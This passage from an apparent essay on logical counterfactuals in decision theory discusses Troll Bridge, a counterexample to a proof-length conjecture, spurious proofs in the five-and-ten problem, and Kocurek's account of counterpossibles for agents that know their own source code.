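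An agent that weighed the risk would cross whenever its probability *r* that the bridge explodes was below one half, because crossing is worth 10(1 − *r*) − 10*r*. The agent in the example would refuse to cross even if the payoff for an explosion were only −0.000001, which would make crossing worthwhile at almost any level of risk. Learning from experience does not solve the problem. An agent that learns from repeated trials and also reasons about proofs may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again.

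*Troll Bridge* argues that this doesn't depend on arbitrary details, such as what the agent does when two acts are tied, because the troll can be adjusted to match them. For example, it can also punish crossing that results from a tie. A simple reinforcement learner, by contrast, doesn't look for proofs, and if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it keeps crossing.

The post compares the problem to the smoking lesion. In both, an internal fault (inconsistency or the lesion) makes the agent more likely to perform an act and separately causes harm, and the agent avoids the act because it would be evidence of the fault. Proof-based agents can make this error because, like EDT, they evaluate an act by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows. The chicken rule stops an agent from ruling out its own acts, but the agent can still treat an act as a symptom.

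### Counting the steps of a proof

When logic proves too many conditionals, keeping only those with short proofs does not solve the problem. Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that if PA has a short proof of "if A, then B" and either no proof or only a much longer one of "if A, then not B", then B is what would really happen if A were true. The post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows why this conjecture fails.

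An agent chooses 1 or 2. Choosing 2 yields 5, while choosing 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent chooses 1 only if PA proves that choosing 1 yields 10. Intuitively, if it chose 1 it would get 10, because PA is consistent.

PA can prove otherwise. Suppose the agent chooses 1 and gets something other than 0, and call this statement S. Then PA must be consistent, and the agent must have found a proof that choosing 1 yields 10. PA can prove that the agent found it, so PA proves that the agent chooses 1 and gets 10. Since PA is consistent, it can't also refute S. So if we add S to PA, the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes S, which means that it proves "if the agent chooses 1, it gets 0".

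PA has no proof of the opposite. So by Garrabrant's criterion, if the agent chose 1, it would get 0 and arithmetic would be inconsistent. If the length of the agent's search is limited, there are proofs both that choosing 1 yields 0 and that it yields 10. The proof that it yields 0 is short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of the limit. Any proof that it yields 10 must be longer than the limit, or the agent would have found it and chosen 1.

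According to the post, the argument goes wrong by starting from the agent's choice and inferring that its search must have succeeded, even though the search produces the choice. CDT blocks this kind of inference in a causal graph by overwriting the node for the act and leaving its causes unchanged. Logic has no agreed equivalent. Each line of a proof follows from earlier lines whether the proof traces what depends on the choice or what the choice depends on, and you can't tell which from the number of lines.

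### Supposing what logic rules out

A proposal sketched on LessWrong would let an agent suppose anything that it does not explicitly know to be false. For example, someone who has not factorised 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that 7,742, which is twice as large, has exactly four divisors. The supposition is false, since 3,871 is 7 × 553, but the inference is sensible and does not affect the rest of arithmetic. Once they find the factors, they have to give up the supposition. Similarly, an agent can suppose each of its possible outputs until it has finished deciding.

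This makes sense of the chess program and of most human deliberation. It also implies that what is possible changes as the agent thinks, which the objector under Soares's essay complained about. Leong's erasure of knowledge goes further and restores options that the agent has already ruled out. But deciding which suppositions are allowed does not determine what follows from them. When the agent in five-and-ten completes the spurious proof, it has not yet concluded that it will reject the ten, so taking the ten is still a permissible supposition. The agent then infers from the conditional it has just proved that taking the ten would bring nothing.

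Researchers who worked on Troll Bridge have tried giving up the assumption that an agent must accept whatever it can prove about an act. They compare counterfactual beliefs to probabilities. Probability theory constrains how probabilities fit together but doesn't determine which ones to start with, and perhaps there is likewise no single correct answer to what would happen if a program returned something else. The one firm requirement is that when the agent performs an act, its belief about what would follow must match what happens.

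An agent with this much freedom can believe that crossing would be worth 10 even if it has a proof to the contrary, and so it crosses. But the requirement is too weak for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the prizes are $1 and $10, the predictor is perfect, and the agent plays many rounds. When it one-boxes, it gets $10 and may believe that it would have got $11 by taking both boxes. When it two-boxes, it gets $1 and may believe that it would have got nothing by one-boxing. No observation refutes either belief, so the agent can keep two-boxing indefinitely.

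The researchers themselves object that this freedom could let somebody exploit the agent. If its counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and is sure to lose money on. They therefore want the two kinds of expectation to agree in practice without the agent deriving one from the other. In the Troll Bridge problem, a hypothetical proof that crossing yields −10 would lower the conditional expectation but could leave the counterfactual one at 10. The agent would then cross because it expected 10, and the troll would not blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing yields −10 would no longer guarantee that its conclusion was true, so Löb's theorem would not apply and both expectations could stay at 10.

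Nobody has constructed beliefs that behave this way. The proposal also leaves open what its agent would do about the termite letter, where conditional expectations favour paying. If the agent's counterfactual expectations have to agree with its conditional ones, it is hard to see how it could refuse.

Philosophers have worked on counterpossibles for longer, and one of them, Kocurek, thinks decision theorists worry about them too much. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* first argues that FDT seldom needs them. "If my decision algorithm recommended one-boxing" is impossible only if "my decision algorithm" refers to the particular function the agent actually uses. If it refers to whichever function the agent uses in the situation being imagined, the supposition is possible, because the agent could have used a different one. This resembles Schwarz's suggestion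 that an agent imagine being another kind of person. Kocurek thinks this reading is enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion. But like Schwarz's suggestion, it doesn't seem to cover an opponent who arrived at the same algorithm independently.

Most people don't know which function describes their decisions, so Kocurek's reading suits them better than the one in FDT. An agent that is certain of its own source code, like every program in the examples above, can't avoid counterpossibles so easily. Kocurek claims that the problem is solvable for such agents but leaves open how best to solve it.

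Supposing something impossible seems to break the rules of probability. Someone who supposes that a statement is both true and false would have to give probability 1 to both the statement and its negation, but the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek answers that "not" has two uses. A theorist describing the agent's beliefs uses it in the ordinary way, and the ordinary rules apply to that description. The agent making the supposition may be using the word differently, as a logician with unorthodox views does. The theorist can then report the supposition without contradiction.

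This suggests that we can evaluate counterpossibles in general by looking for other interpretations of the words that make the "if" clause true, then checking whether the rest is true as well. In five-and-ten, the agent could let the name of its own program stand for a program that returns the ten. Under that interpretation, the universe pays $10, because it pays whatever that program takes. The agent therefore gets the correct answer even if its actual program returns something else.

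Kocurek acknowledges that many interpretations are possible and only some are reasonable in a given context, so "in a sense" the problem remains. In Newcomb's problem, the better choice depends on which interpretation is selected. If the agent reinterprets the name of its program only where the name describes its own choice, the prediction stays the same and two-boxing yields $1,000 more. If it also reinterprets the name where it describes what the predictor modelled, the prediction changes with the choice and one-boxing yields more. The agent needs a reason to treat the predictor's model and its own decision as the same computation before it can prefer the wider reinterpretation.
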